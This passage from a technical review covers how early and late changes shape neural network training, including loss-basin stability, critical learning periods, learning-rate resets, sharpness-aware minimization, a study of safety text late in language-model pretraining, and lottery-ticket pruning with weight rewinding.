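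Even so, the result counts against a simple picture in which a network becomes steadily more stable during training, so that more pretraining could only make fine-tuning more stable. Stability depends on the loss surface, and fine-tuning replaces the pretraining surface with one defined by new data and often a new output layer. A checkpoint can be deep in a basin of the pretraining loss and still be near a boundary between two basins of the fine-tuning loss. Kwok and colleagues do not establish which feature of longer pretraining lowers the threshold, and this is only one possible explanation.

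Instability prevents engineers from merging fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, but it may help when they combine the models' predictions instead.

### Basins in pretraining

Van der Wal, Allen-Zhu, Gao, Kim and their colleagues compared scores, losses, answers and weight statistics, but none of them measured the barrier between copies that branch partway through pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched small language models but did not measure the barrier either. Seed studies and late continuations like these cannot show at which step a large language model's basin is determined, if there is such a step.

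The closest available evidence comes from two experiments in which Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of language models. Averaging separately pretrained models produced a model that scored close to random guessing on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the original models were in separate basins. They also averaged models from continued pretraining, in which an already trained model is trained further on mathematical text. The result did slightly better than pooling the models' predictions, which suggests that these models shared a basin.

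Averaging the weights of separately trained models fails, but this is weak evidence that the models learned different things, since a difference in neuron order alone would cause it. The successful averaging of fine-tuned copies is more informative, but those copies branch only after pretraining has finished. The two tests correspond to branching at the start and end of training, and neither covers the period in between, when image classifiers become stable to SGD noise.

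A well-equipped laboratory could run an experiment that branches a language model partway through training. Gao and colleagues report that their model with 1.6 billion weights took 1,536 GPU-hours to train, or two days on 32 GPUs. Branching it after 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of training, with the original run as the second copy each time, would take about 7,800 GPU-hours including the original run, or ten days on the same machines. Measuring the barrier afterwards requires only testing mixtures of the finished models, which takes little compute by comparison.

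An experimenter could save compute by starting from the published PolyPythias checkpoints. They were saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth step. The shuffled data sets are public too. The experimenter would also need the optimizer's internal state at the branch point, or would have to rebuild it over the first steps of each copy. For much larger models, the obstacle is getting the checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, each on 210 billion tokens, but the researchers who trained them have not released the intermediate checkpoints.

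## How changes to data or learning rate act early and late in training

Branching experiments train copies of a network with the same recipe and data source, varying only chance events, so they don't test how a network responds to a deliberate change in its training data. Over 10,000 steps, equal-sized pushes in random directions move the weights about 100 times as far as one push, while systematic pushes in a constant direction move them 10,000 times as far. The shape of the loss limits both movements, but a network that is little affected by reshuffling its data may still respond to different data or a different learning rate.

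### Blurred images at the start

In biology, a critical period is a time in early life when a lack of normal sensory input does lasting harm. For example, kittens raised with one eye covered may never recover full sight in it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in neural networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and blurred the images for the first N epochs by shrinking each from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on the original images for another 160 epochs, the same number they used for a network that never saw blurred images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of the network trained only on original images.

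Blurring the training images for 40 epochs did the most harm when the blur began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began much later. Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable to SGD noise within about five epochs. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that training remains sensitive to blur long after a different data order stops changing which basin the network ends up in.

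The type of corruption also mattered. Turning the images upside down or permuting the class labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that noise contains no information about real images, while blur leads the network to learn that images have no fine detail.

Blur did more harm in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports a similar pattern in networks that can compute only linear functions. These networks had separate pathways for different inputs, like two eyes. They were most sensitive to a fault in one pathway early in training, and deeper networks were more sensitive. The effect therefore doesn't require nonlinearity.

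Achille and colleagues link the sensitive period to the Fisher information, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter the network's predictions. They track its total over all weights:

total Fisher information = average of |gradient of log p(y | x)|²

The average is over images x and labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. This average rose quickly at first and fell once accuracy began to level off, and sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. After a long period of blur, the network relied mostly on its upper layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after sharp images returned. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network forms its strong connections early and then loses the ability to rearrange them.

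### How a low learning rate makes the damage last

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18. His accuracies were about one point lower than the original ones, but accuracy again fell as the blur lasted longer. He then examined the learning rate, which in this recipe falls by 3% per epoch:

learning rate after N epochs = 0.1 × 0.97^N

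A network trained on blurred images for 40 epochs starts on sharp images at a learning rate of 0.03. After 140 epochs of blur, the rate is only 0.0014. When Pawlak reset it to 0.1 at the switch to sharp images, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. Higher restart rates gave better results, and restarting below the rate the schedule had already reached widened the gap. On this account, early blur does lasting damage because later steps are too small to repair it.

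Achille and colleagues had already tested a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, but their rate was 0.001, a hundredth of Pawlak's starting rate. Their test shows that the harm can occur without a falling learning rate, but it does not show whether larger steps could undo it.

Training first on too little data has a similar effect. When new data arrives, engineers would like to continue training their existing model, a practice called warm-starting. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training data, then on all of it. It reached 51.7% accuracy with SGD, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from the start. With Adam the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The accuracies are low partly because the experiments used no data augmentation. Even a few epochs on the smaller set lowered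 the final accuracy. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, lost little or no accuracy from warm-starting.

Pawlak treats warm-starting as another kind of early damage. Starting training on only 1,000 images (2% of the training set) hurt final accuracy more than the image corruptions did. Resetting the learning rate completely closed this accuracy gap.

Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes at which warm-started networks matched fresh ones but took about as long to train. The warm-started networks' final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights. Large steps seem to repair early damage largely by erasing what the network had learned.

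Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain why a network can become hard to change even when its learning rate hasn't fallen. If multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's function unchanged, as normalization layers often ensure approximately, what matters is the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. For plain gradient descent this is

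effective learning rate = η / |w|²

If the weights double in size during training, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter. Lyle and colleagues therefore kept the weights at their original size and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. With this method, final test accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network saw first.

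Lyle and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular addition, a task known for grokking. After several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 still made the network generalize, while raising it to 0.001 did not. The network could therefore still learn new features late in training. They suggest that a high learning rate lets the network leave its basin, but they measured changes in its internal features and did not measure loss barriers.

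### When early blur helps

The harm from early corruption depends on its type. In Pawlak's experiments, moderate changes in brightness or colour saturation caused no measurable loss, while pixelation and several other corruptions of moderate strength lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. Damage can also be missed when only overall accuracy is measured. When he corrupted only some classes at the start, the network later confused them with the others, and resetting the learning rate did less to fix this.

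In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 13 epochs with strong blur, 27 with milder blur, and 160 with mostly sharp images. They kept a fifth of the images blurred in the last stage so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned earlier. This schedule slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images but reduced error on corrupted ones by up to 8.3%. The result doesn't contradict Achille and colleagues, who removed the blur completely and tested on ordinary images. It shows that an early change can have a lasting effect that helps on one test and hurts on another.

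### Weight decay and augmentation

Weight decay also has its main effect early. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers for 200 epochs and switched weight decay on or off at different points. Stopping it after about epoch 100 made no difference to test accuracy. Starting it at epoch 50 instead of at the beginning raised the error from 5% to 7%, and using it only for the first 50 epochs gave almost the full benefit. By contrast, a 50-epoch window of data augmentation helped about equally at any point in the run.

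Late changes to weight decay still moved the weights. Golatkar and colleagues plotted the training paths in two dimensions. Runs where weight decay stopped at epoch 25 or 50 ended in different regions, while runs where it stopped at epoch 75 or later ended close together. They conclude that early weight decay steers training towards a region with many good solutions, and that later changes only move the network among them. The plot doesn't establish that the later runs share a basin, because two dimensions can hide loss barriers between them.

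This has a practical use. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to detect the end of the critical period during training. They measured how far the weights had turned away from their initial direction:

distance = 1 − (w0 · wt) / (|w0| |wt|)

The distance grows quickly at first and then levels off. When its curve became flat enough, the researchers stopped showing the network three altered copies of each image per epoch. This and similar reductions in computation cut training time by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

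### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, explain how the learning rate η can affect training from early on. Training is unstable where the curvature h exceeds 2/η, and curvature tends to rise early in a run. In their model, it rises until the steepest direction becomes unstable, which they call the break-even point. If it rises further, the weights bounce away from the valley floor into a flatter area, so the curvature stays below this limit for the rest of the run.

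SGD noise lowers the limit. If the curvature varies between training examples with variance s², a run with batch size B and N training examples is stable only if

(1 − ηh)² + s²η²(N − B) / (B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

The second term disappears when the batch is the whole training set and grows as the batch shrinks. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch therefore makes the run reach its limit at a lower curvature.

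Jastrzębski and colleagues measured a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates. The gradient variance in the table is the variance of the gradients of individual examples along the direction in which they differ most.

| Learning rate | Limit without noise, 2/η | Highest curvature in the run | Highest gradient variance in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 26 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 211 | 3.30 |

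The curvature came close to the simple limit in both runs. The agreement is only rough, because the measured values were slightly above the limit and noise should have kept them below it. The curvature peaked when training accuracy was near 60%. The same pattern appeared in other networks, including DenseNet on ImageNet and a fine-tuned BERT.

Gradient variance fell with curvature because the steepest direction tends to be the one in which the examples' gradients differ most. A smaller batch makes each gradient estimate noisier, but it also leads training to regions where the examples' gradients differ less. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained one network with batches of 10 and another with batches of 100, then measured both with the same batch size. Total gradient variance peaked at 5.56 in the network trained with batches of 10 and at 10.86 in the other. The noise scale ηN/B leaves out this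 effect because it depends only on the training settings, not on the network's weights.

The table compares whole runs at different learning rates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the early rate. Under their model, a later increase would also matter. If a network has settled at a curvature of 200 with a learning rate of 0.01 and the rate then rises to 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηh = −19, so the weights leave the valley almost immediately. This may be how a learning-rate reset lets a network recover from early blur. Early rates may seem decisive partly because ordinary schedules only lower the rate afterwards.

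### Changing the optimizer at the end

Curvature can also change late in training without a higher learning rate. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a variant of SGD that favours flat areas of the loss. At each step it moves a short distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

new w = w − η × gradient at (w + ρ·g/|g|)

In a narrow valley, the gradient grows quickly uphill, so SAM takes larger steps than SGD and has more trouble settling there. Take a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature, and for simplicity let SAM's uphill move be ρg, where g is the gradient at w. Each SAM step then multiplies w by 1 − ηh(1 + ρh). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the highest stable curvature is about 12.4 for SAM, compared with 20 for ordinary gradient descent. At a curvature of 16, ordinary gradient descent multiplies w by −0.6 per step and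 converges, while SAM multiplies it by −1.88 and diverges.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained image classifiers with SGD and switched to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) at different points. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five of 200 epochs gave almost the same test error as using it throughout. In their experiments, a short final stretch of SAM also gave a solution about as flat as full SAM training did. But networks trained with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest had substantially higher test error and sharper minima than networks trained with SAM throughout.

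Switching from SGD to SAM late in training left the network in the same valley of the loss. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found no loss barrier when they interpolated between the SGD solution and the one that finished with SAM. Their explanation is that SAM quickly leaves the sharp part of the valley floor, stops higher up where the surface is flatter, and then descends to a flatter part of the floor. They prove that the weights stay in the valley under certain conditions, but only for a loss with one weight.

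A network's resistance to images altered to make it fail can also change late in training. Adversarial training uses such images. Starting it at epoch 180 of 200 made the network about as resistant as one trained this way throughout, with a slight increase in error on ordinary images.

These results are compatible with those on weight decay, which had to start early to help, because methods that act on training in different ways need not help at the same time. SAM immediately makes the current minimum unstable. Late weight decay changes the size of the weights, but in the runs of Golatkar and colleagues this did not lead to a better solution.

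### The last text a language model sees

The effects of a late change can also stay hidden until further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of the language model OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each, about 1% of the earlier amount. Each copy was trained on a different kind of text, such as educational web text or safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them).

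All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Afterwards, the web and safety copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained both copies with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The goal was to make the models more helpful, but the training also made them refuse fewer harmful requests.

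| Test of harmful requests | Refusals lost by the web copy | Refusals lost by the safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The same difference appeared when the copies learned to find greatest common divisors through reinforcement learning. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

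The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Preference training lowered refusal by an average of about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 points when it came first.

Lu and colleagues repeated the later training with three seeds, but not the final pretraining window, so part of the difference between two copies could come from noise in that window. Other results make the content of the training text a more likely cause. A second copy trained on filtered web text gained no protection, a new safety copy that saw its text only once kept most of the protection, and the effect also appeared in a Pythia model with a billion weights.

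The matching scores are also weak evidence that the copies were similar, because they scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would give the same score. The safety copy kept more refusals, but it also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability after preference training.

The "final" window came last in this experiment, but very early compared with a full OLMo run, which uses about 4 trillion tokens. When Lu and colleagues started the same 500-million-token window after 504 billion tokens, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, which is smaller than the variation between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, the advantage was about 0.5 points. Shrinking the window at the original checkpoint also reduced the advantage, which was clear at 50 million tokens and almost gone at 5 million. The window's share of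 training seems to matter more than its number of tokens. If so, a full-sized run would need a final window of roughly 4 to 40 billion tokens to show the effect.

This case bears on the debate over path dependence because two models behave alike on the tests but still differ as a result of their training. A safety check before the last stage of training could miss this difference.

### Early basins and late changes

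These results are compatible with early basin selection because that claim is about copies that train with the same recipe and differ only in their noise. Changing the data or weight decay changes the loss surface, while changing the learning rate or optimizer can change which parts of an unchanged surface are stable.

Under a fixed recipe, early training determines which loss basin the network ends up in, although a later shuffle of the data can still change many individual answers. The benefit of weight decay also depends on the early epochs. Training on blurred images early does lasting harm to fine visual features at low learning rates, but raising the rate late can largely repair the damage. Curvature and resistance to attack can still change until the last epochs. In language models, late data can also change how the model responds to further training, if they make up a large enough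 share of the run.

The switch to SAM shows that a late change can alter these properties without moving the network to another basin. A large increase in the learning rate may move it. This is plausible because Hepburn and colleagues found that high learning rates can create barriers between networks that would otherwise be linearly connected. Pawlak, and Lyle and colleagues, measured accuracy and features after such increases but not barriers, so their results don't rule this out.

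To test the effect of a late learning rate reset, one could train a ResNet-20 to the end, reset its learning rate to 0.1, and continue training two copies with different data orders. A barrier between the finished copies would show that sensitivity to SGD noise can return in a trained network. Zero barriers between the copies, and between each copy and the original network, would show that the reset repairs early damage without moving the network out of its basin.

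## Rewinding: what an early checkpoint has that the initialization lacks

Engineers who want a smaller network also care whether a network stays in its basin when training restarts. They delete most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their values at an early checkpoint, and train again. If the checkpoint is from a few hundred or a few thousand steps into training, the smaller network can match the full one's accuracy. Resetting the weights to the initialization instead usually gives lower accuracy, except when the network is small and the task easy. Comparing the two starting points is a direct way to find out what the first steps of training achieve.

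### Pruning and lottery tickets

Pruning removes weights from a network by fixing them at zero. The simplest rule removes the weights that are already closest to zero. After some further training, a pruned network often matches the original's accuracy with a tenth of its weights. Training the same small network from new random weights usually gives lower accuracy, so engineers have to train the large network first.

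Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that this restriction comes from the starting values. On their hypothesis, a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting values, would match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they used a procedure now called iterative magnitude pruning:

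1. Draw random initial weights and train the network to the end.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Set every surviving weight back to its initial value.
4. Train the smaller network to the end, then repeat from step 2.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds. Eight rounds leave 16.8% and fifteen leave 3.5%. Every round needs a full training run, so the procedure finds the subnetwork only after repeated training and saves no computation.

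Resetting the surviving weights to their initial values worked on LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, the pruned network (the "winning ticket") reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full one. Frankle and Carbin then kept the mask (the list of surviving weights) but drew new random values for those weights. The redrawn networks lost accuracy once only 21% of the weights remained, while the winning tickets kept theirs until about 3% remained. So the mask alone doesn't explain the winning tickets' success. Their weights also didn't start close to their final values, since they moved further during training than the other weights did.

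On deeper networks, whether the procedure worked depended on the learning rate. At the usual rate of 0.1, pruned versions of VGG-19 and a 20-layer ResNet did no better than the same networks with new random weights. At 0.01 they did better, but the best pruned ResNet reached 89.5% accuracy, a point below the full network trained at 0.1. With a long warm-up, the procedure also worked for VGG-19 at 0.1. Frankle and Carbin found no settings that worked for the ResNet at that rate, and did not determine why.

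### Rewinding to step k

Frankle and colleagues changed the third step of the procedure. They set the surviving weights back to their values at step k of the first run:

starting weights for the next round = mask × W_k

With k = 0, this is the original procedure. They pruned each network to the smallest size at which some value of k still gave full accuracy, leaving 16.8% of the weights in ResNet-20 and 1.5% in VGG-16. The table gives the accuracy lost relative to the full network. In the last column, "stable" means the same as in the branching experiments.

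| Network | Full accuracy | Loss when k = 0 | Loss with redrawn weights | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | initialization |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 3.2 points | 2.9 points | iteration 500 (0.8% of training) |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 2.8 points | 2.7 points | iteration 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.4 points | 2.7 points | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
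| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 2.4 points | 2.6 points | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

For the four larger networks, the original initial values worked no better than new random ones. Randomly chosen masks also did about as well, except on VGG-16, where they did worse.

To see why, Frankle and colleagues ran the branching experiment on the pruned networks, copying the masked W_k instead of the full W_k. At k = 0, the pruned networks that matched the full network's accuracy were stable, and the rest were unstable. The stable group included ResNet-20 and VGG-16 when trained with a lower learning rate or a long warm-up, the two changes that had recovered winning tickets in 2018. As k increased, the unstable networks became stable and, at nearly the same k, matched the full network's accuracy.

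The pruned networks also became stable sooner than the unpruned ones, except for VGG-16, where both became stable at the same step. The gap was largest for ResNet-50 (epoch 5 versus 18) and Inception-v3 (epoch 6 versus 28). Rewinding also let pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 reach zero training error, which they could not do from the initialization. The loss of accuracy at k = 0 is therefore at least partly a failure to optimize.

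### Does instability cause the loss of accuracy?

A plausible explanation is that a mask can stop fitting when the SGD noise changes. The mask keeps the weights that ended up large in the basin the previous run reached, and each round of pruning then trains with a new noise sample. If the new noise sends the network to a different basin, the network may need weights that the mask deleted. A stable network returns to the same basin, where the mask still fits.

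Two later studies, reviewed in *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025), support this account. Evci and colleagues found in 2022 that winning tickets occur only in the same basin as the network that supplied the mask. A 2023 study found that each round of successful pruning produces a network linearly connected to the one from the previous round.

But instability can lower accuracy only when something, such as a mask, ties the network to one basin. The unpruned ResNet-20 is unstable at initialization and still trains to full accuracy, whichever basin it ends in.

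Stability does not guarantee full accuracy either. LeNet with redrawn weights had only a slight barrier between its copies, yet it lost 0.8 points. When Frankle and colleagues pruned ResNet-20 to below 13.4% of its weights, rewinding still lowered its error as it became stable, but no value of k they tried restored full accuracy.

The timing also agrees over only part of the pruning range. ResNet-20 became stable and reached full accuracy at about the same k when between 51% and 13% of its weights remained, and VGG-16 did so between 6.9% and 1.5%. With milder pruning, the two happened at different values of k. Changing k also alters the weights in many ways at once, so a better starting point could produce both the stability and the accuracy.

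### Using one network's mask on another

A stronger test changes how well the mask fits the basin while leaving the starting weights alone. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They trained two networks, A and B, from different initializations, pruned A to obtain a mask, and applied the mask to B. Such transfers usually fail, but Sharma and colleagues had made one work by first aligning the two networks' neurons.

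Adnan and colleagues likewise aligned the two trained networks, using activation matching, and reordered A's mask to fit B. They then trained B with the mask, starting from either its initialization or a checkpoint. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the weights left.

| Starting weights and mask | Usual width, from initialization | Usual width, from epoch 25 | 16 times the width, from initialization | 16 times the width, from epoch 25 |
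|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights, A's mask | 87.8% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| B's weights, A's mask unchanged | 86.9% | 87.0% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| B's weights, A's mask reordered | 87.2% | 88.2% | 95.4% | 96.1% |

At the usual width, B's checkpoint gave almost no benefit with the unchanged mask. The same checkpoint gained 1 point with the reordered mask, and A's checkpoint gained 2.6 points with A's own mask. If rewinding helped only because the weights had already been partly trained, all three networks should have improved equally. An early checkpoint is most useful when the mask fits the basin that the checkpoint leads to, as the mechanism predicts.

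From the initialization, reordering the neurons helped by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The instability of the initialization would explain this, because the researchers matched the neurons to the basin that B reached in one run, and a new run from the same initial weights can end in a different basin.

Reordering worked almost perfectly in the widest network, where neuron alignment is most accurate. These wide networks lost little accuracy in any case, since 5% of their weights is still more than ten times the size of a full ResNet-20. Reordering helped much less on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights, rewound to epoch 10, reached 71.4% accuracy with its own mask, 66.3% with a reordered one and 65.5% with an unchanged one. Adnan and colleagues suggest that the search for the reordering was too inaccurate. Rewinding to epoch 50 of 80 instead of epoch 10 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 9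 to 11 points with every kind of mask.

They also measured how often ResNet-20 networks pruned to 10% of their weights disagreed on CIFAR-10 test images. Five copies with the same mask and starting weights, trained with different data orders, disagreed on 3.5% of the images, the same rate Frankle and colleagues had found for copies from a stable checkpoint. Five networks pruned separately from different seeds disagreed on 9.3%, and five with reordered masks on new initializations disagreed on 10.7%.

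An early checkpoint of a full network leaves many of the network's final predictions undetermined, so most of this agreement must come from the mask. The mask contains information from the end of an earlier run because it depends on which weights were large at that point.

### Rewinding only the learning rate

If the weights only have to lie in the basin that the mask came from, the final weights should serve as well as the early ones. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared three ways to retrain a network after pruning:

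| Method | Weights at the start of retraining | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | final | stays at its last, lowest value |
| Weight rewinding | from an earlier epoch | repeats the schedule from that epoch |
| Learning rate rewinding | final | repeats the schedule from an earlier epoch |

For example, the ResNet-56 trained for 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that fell to 0.01 at epoch 91 and to 0.001 at epoch 136. Over 91 epochs of retraining, fine-tuning uses 0.001 throughout, while both rewinding methods use 0.01 for 45 epochs and then 0.001. Weight rewinding also resets the weights to their values at epoch 91.

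Learning rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding in every setting tested, on image classifiers and on a translation model. Both beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original run. Weight rewinding lost its advantage when the weights were reset to the initialization.

Weights from an early step seem to have no special advantage. Weights from the end of the run do at least as well, and the initialization is the one starting point that fails. The early checkpoint is interesting because so little training has happened by then. Renda and colleagues point out that weight rewinding undoes most of the training but loses little accuracy, so much of the value must be in the mask.

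Rewinding even to the initialization did no harm when whole filters were removed instead of single weights. A network pruned this way is an ordinary, narrower network, and earlier work had found that such networks train equally well from fresh random weights. The need for an early checkpoint is therefore specific to networks with many scattered weights removed.

Learning rate rewinding also takes a lot of compute. It needed eight rounds of pruning, or nine training runs of 90 epochs each, to produce a ResNet-50 that matched the full network's accuracy with about a sixth of the weights.

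### What changes in the first few hundred steps

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, tracked the weights and their signs, along with the gradients, during the first ten epochs of training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In about the first ten iterations, the gradients are very large, the weights move quickly away from their initial values, and many weights change sign.

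Over the next few hundred iterations, accuracy climbs quickly and reaches 55% by the end of the first epoch. The weights grow, and more of them change sign. The gradients shrink to a minimum after about 200 iterations, then rise again and level off by iteration 500. After that the weights keep changing in the same directions, but more and more slowly. Accuracy is close to 80% by iteration 2,000. Rewinding to iteration 500 is enough for a pruned ResNet-20 that keeps 16.8% of its weights to match the full network, and rewinding later than iteration 2,000 brings almost no further gain.

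The shape of the loss changes over the same period. According to earlier studies that Frankle, Schwab and Morcos review, the loss at initialization curves strongly upwards in some directions and strongly downwards in others. The downward curvature soon almost disappears, and a few steep upward directions stand out. Since downward curvature widens small gaps between copies, this change may partly explain why the checkpoint is more stable than the initialization. Networks trained on ImageNet keep much more of the downward curvature and also become stable later in training, but nobody has yet shown that one causes the other.

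### Signs, magnitudes and arrangement

A 2019 study of small networks found that the signs of the weights were enough to make a pruned network trainable, whatever the magnitudes. If that held for larger networks, the early phase of training would only have to set the signs.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos tested this by giving a pruned ResNet-20 the signs from one step of training and the magnitudes from another:

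| Signs from | Magnitudes from | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| iteration 500 | iteration 500 | as high as with normal rewinding |
| iteration 500 | initialization | no better than from the initialization |
| iteration 500 | a new random draw | no better than from the initialization |
| initialization | iteration 500 | clearly better than from the initialization |

Keeping the signs and redrawing the magnitudes therefore lost everything the network had gained in 500 iterations. At iteration 2,000 the signs mattered more. Combining the signs from that step with the initial magnitudes did about as well as combining the initial signs with the magnitudes from that step, although neither matched the true checkpoint. Only 9% of the signs changed between iterations 500 and 2,000, so those signs must be important.

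By iteration 500, the right value for one weight already depends on the values of others, so drawing weights independently cannot recreate the checkpoint. Random weights with the right statistics would be enough if the early phase only did something simple to the weights as a group, such as making them larger. The researchers tested this by shuffling the checkpoint's weights among positions, which keeps the set of values and changes only where they are. Shuffling within layers, or across the whole network, reduced accuracy to the level of the initialization. By contrast, shuffling a fresh initialization within a layer makes no difference on average, because each weight is an independent draw from the same distribution.

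Shuffling only within each convolutional filter (a small group of weights applied to one patch of the image at a time) did slightly less damage, but it also changed the weights less. Shuffling only among weights of the same sign restored much of the accuracy when done within filters. When done across whole layers, it restored a little at iteration 500 and much more at iteration 2,000.

Some of these results may reflect only the size of the change. When the researchers added random noise to the checkpoint from iteration 500, accuracy fell to the level of the initialization once the noise reached between half and all of the spread of the initial weights. The checkpoint from iteration 2,000 tolerated noise equal to the full spread and kept some of its advantage at twice that. This increase in tolerance over training resembles what Kwok and colleagues found with single changes to an unpruned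 network.

Across all the experiments, larger changes went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.67 at iteration 500 and −0.73 at iteration 2,000. The swaps of signs and magnitudes fitted this pattern worst, because changes of similar size had very different effects. The size of a change therefore does not fully explain its effect on accuracy.

### Later evidence that signs are enough

Two groups returned to the question in 2025 and found that the signs do carry most of the information when taken from later in training.

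Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three pruning methods that left 10% of its weights. AC/DC alternates between training the full network and the pruned one. RiGL changes the mask during training using gradients for the missing weights. STR gradually pushes small weights to zero. They then kept each method's final mask and trained again, taking either the signs or the magnitudes of the weights from the earlier run and drawing the other at random.

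| Starting weights, with the final mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random magnitudes | 74.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Signs from epoch 30, random magnitudes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| Magnitudes from epoch 10, random signs | 70.9% | 72.3% | 68.0% |
| Signs and magnitudes random | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |

Weight signs from epoch 30 recovered the full accuracy, while learned magnitudes gave almost no benefit without the signs. About half of the signs changed between initialization and the end of training, most of them by epoch 10, so an initial sign predicts the final one no better than chance. On this evidence, the initialization mainly lacks the right signs.

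When networks with the same masks were trained from random weights, their weights' signs never settled in this way. To help pruned networks change these signs, Gadhikar and colleagues made each weight the product of two trainable numbers. This improved training from scratch but did not close the gap to methods that start with the full network.

Oh and colleagues explain that the 2020 experiment failed because it also reset the normalization layers. The scaling factors in those layers start at 1 and almost always stay positive, so their signs carry no information, and resetting them loses whatever their magnitudes had learned. The researchers took a network with about 9% of its weights remaining, trained with learning rate rewinding on CIFAR-100, and redrew the weight magnitudes while keeping the signs. The network left its basin only when they also reset the normalization layers.

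They then changed the pruning procedure so that, at every training step, the network runs with a random mixture of its current normalization values and the initial ones, so that it learns to work with either. With the signs and mask from this procedure, a randomly initialized network can reach accuracy comparable to the full network's.

Part of the disagreement probably also comes from when the signs were taken. Iteration 500 of ResNet-20 is little more than one epoch into training, whereas Gadhikar and colleagues used signs from epochs 10 and 30, and Oh and colleagues used signs from the end of training. Even in the 2020 experiment, signs were more useful at iteration 2,000 than at iteration 500.

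Oh and colleagues regard this as progress towards the original hypothesis, and think weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding avoid the hypothesis by starting from trained weights. But their own starting point also contains the result of a long training run, reduced to one sign per surviving weight. Their result shows how little of a trained network one has to keep, but not that a useful subnetwork can be found without training.

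### What data the early phase needs

To find out what information a network takes from the data in its first training steps, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos trained a full ResNet-20 on a substitute task and used the resulting weights as the initialization for the whole pruning procedure.

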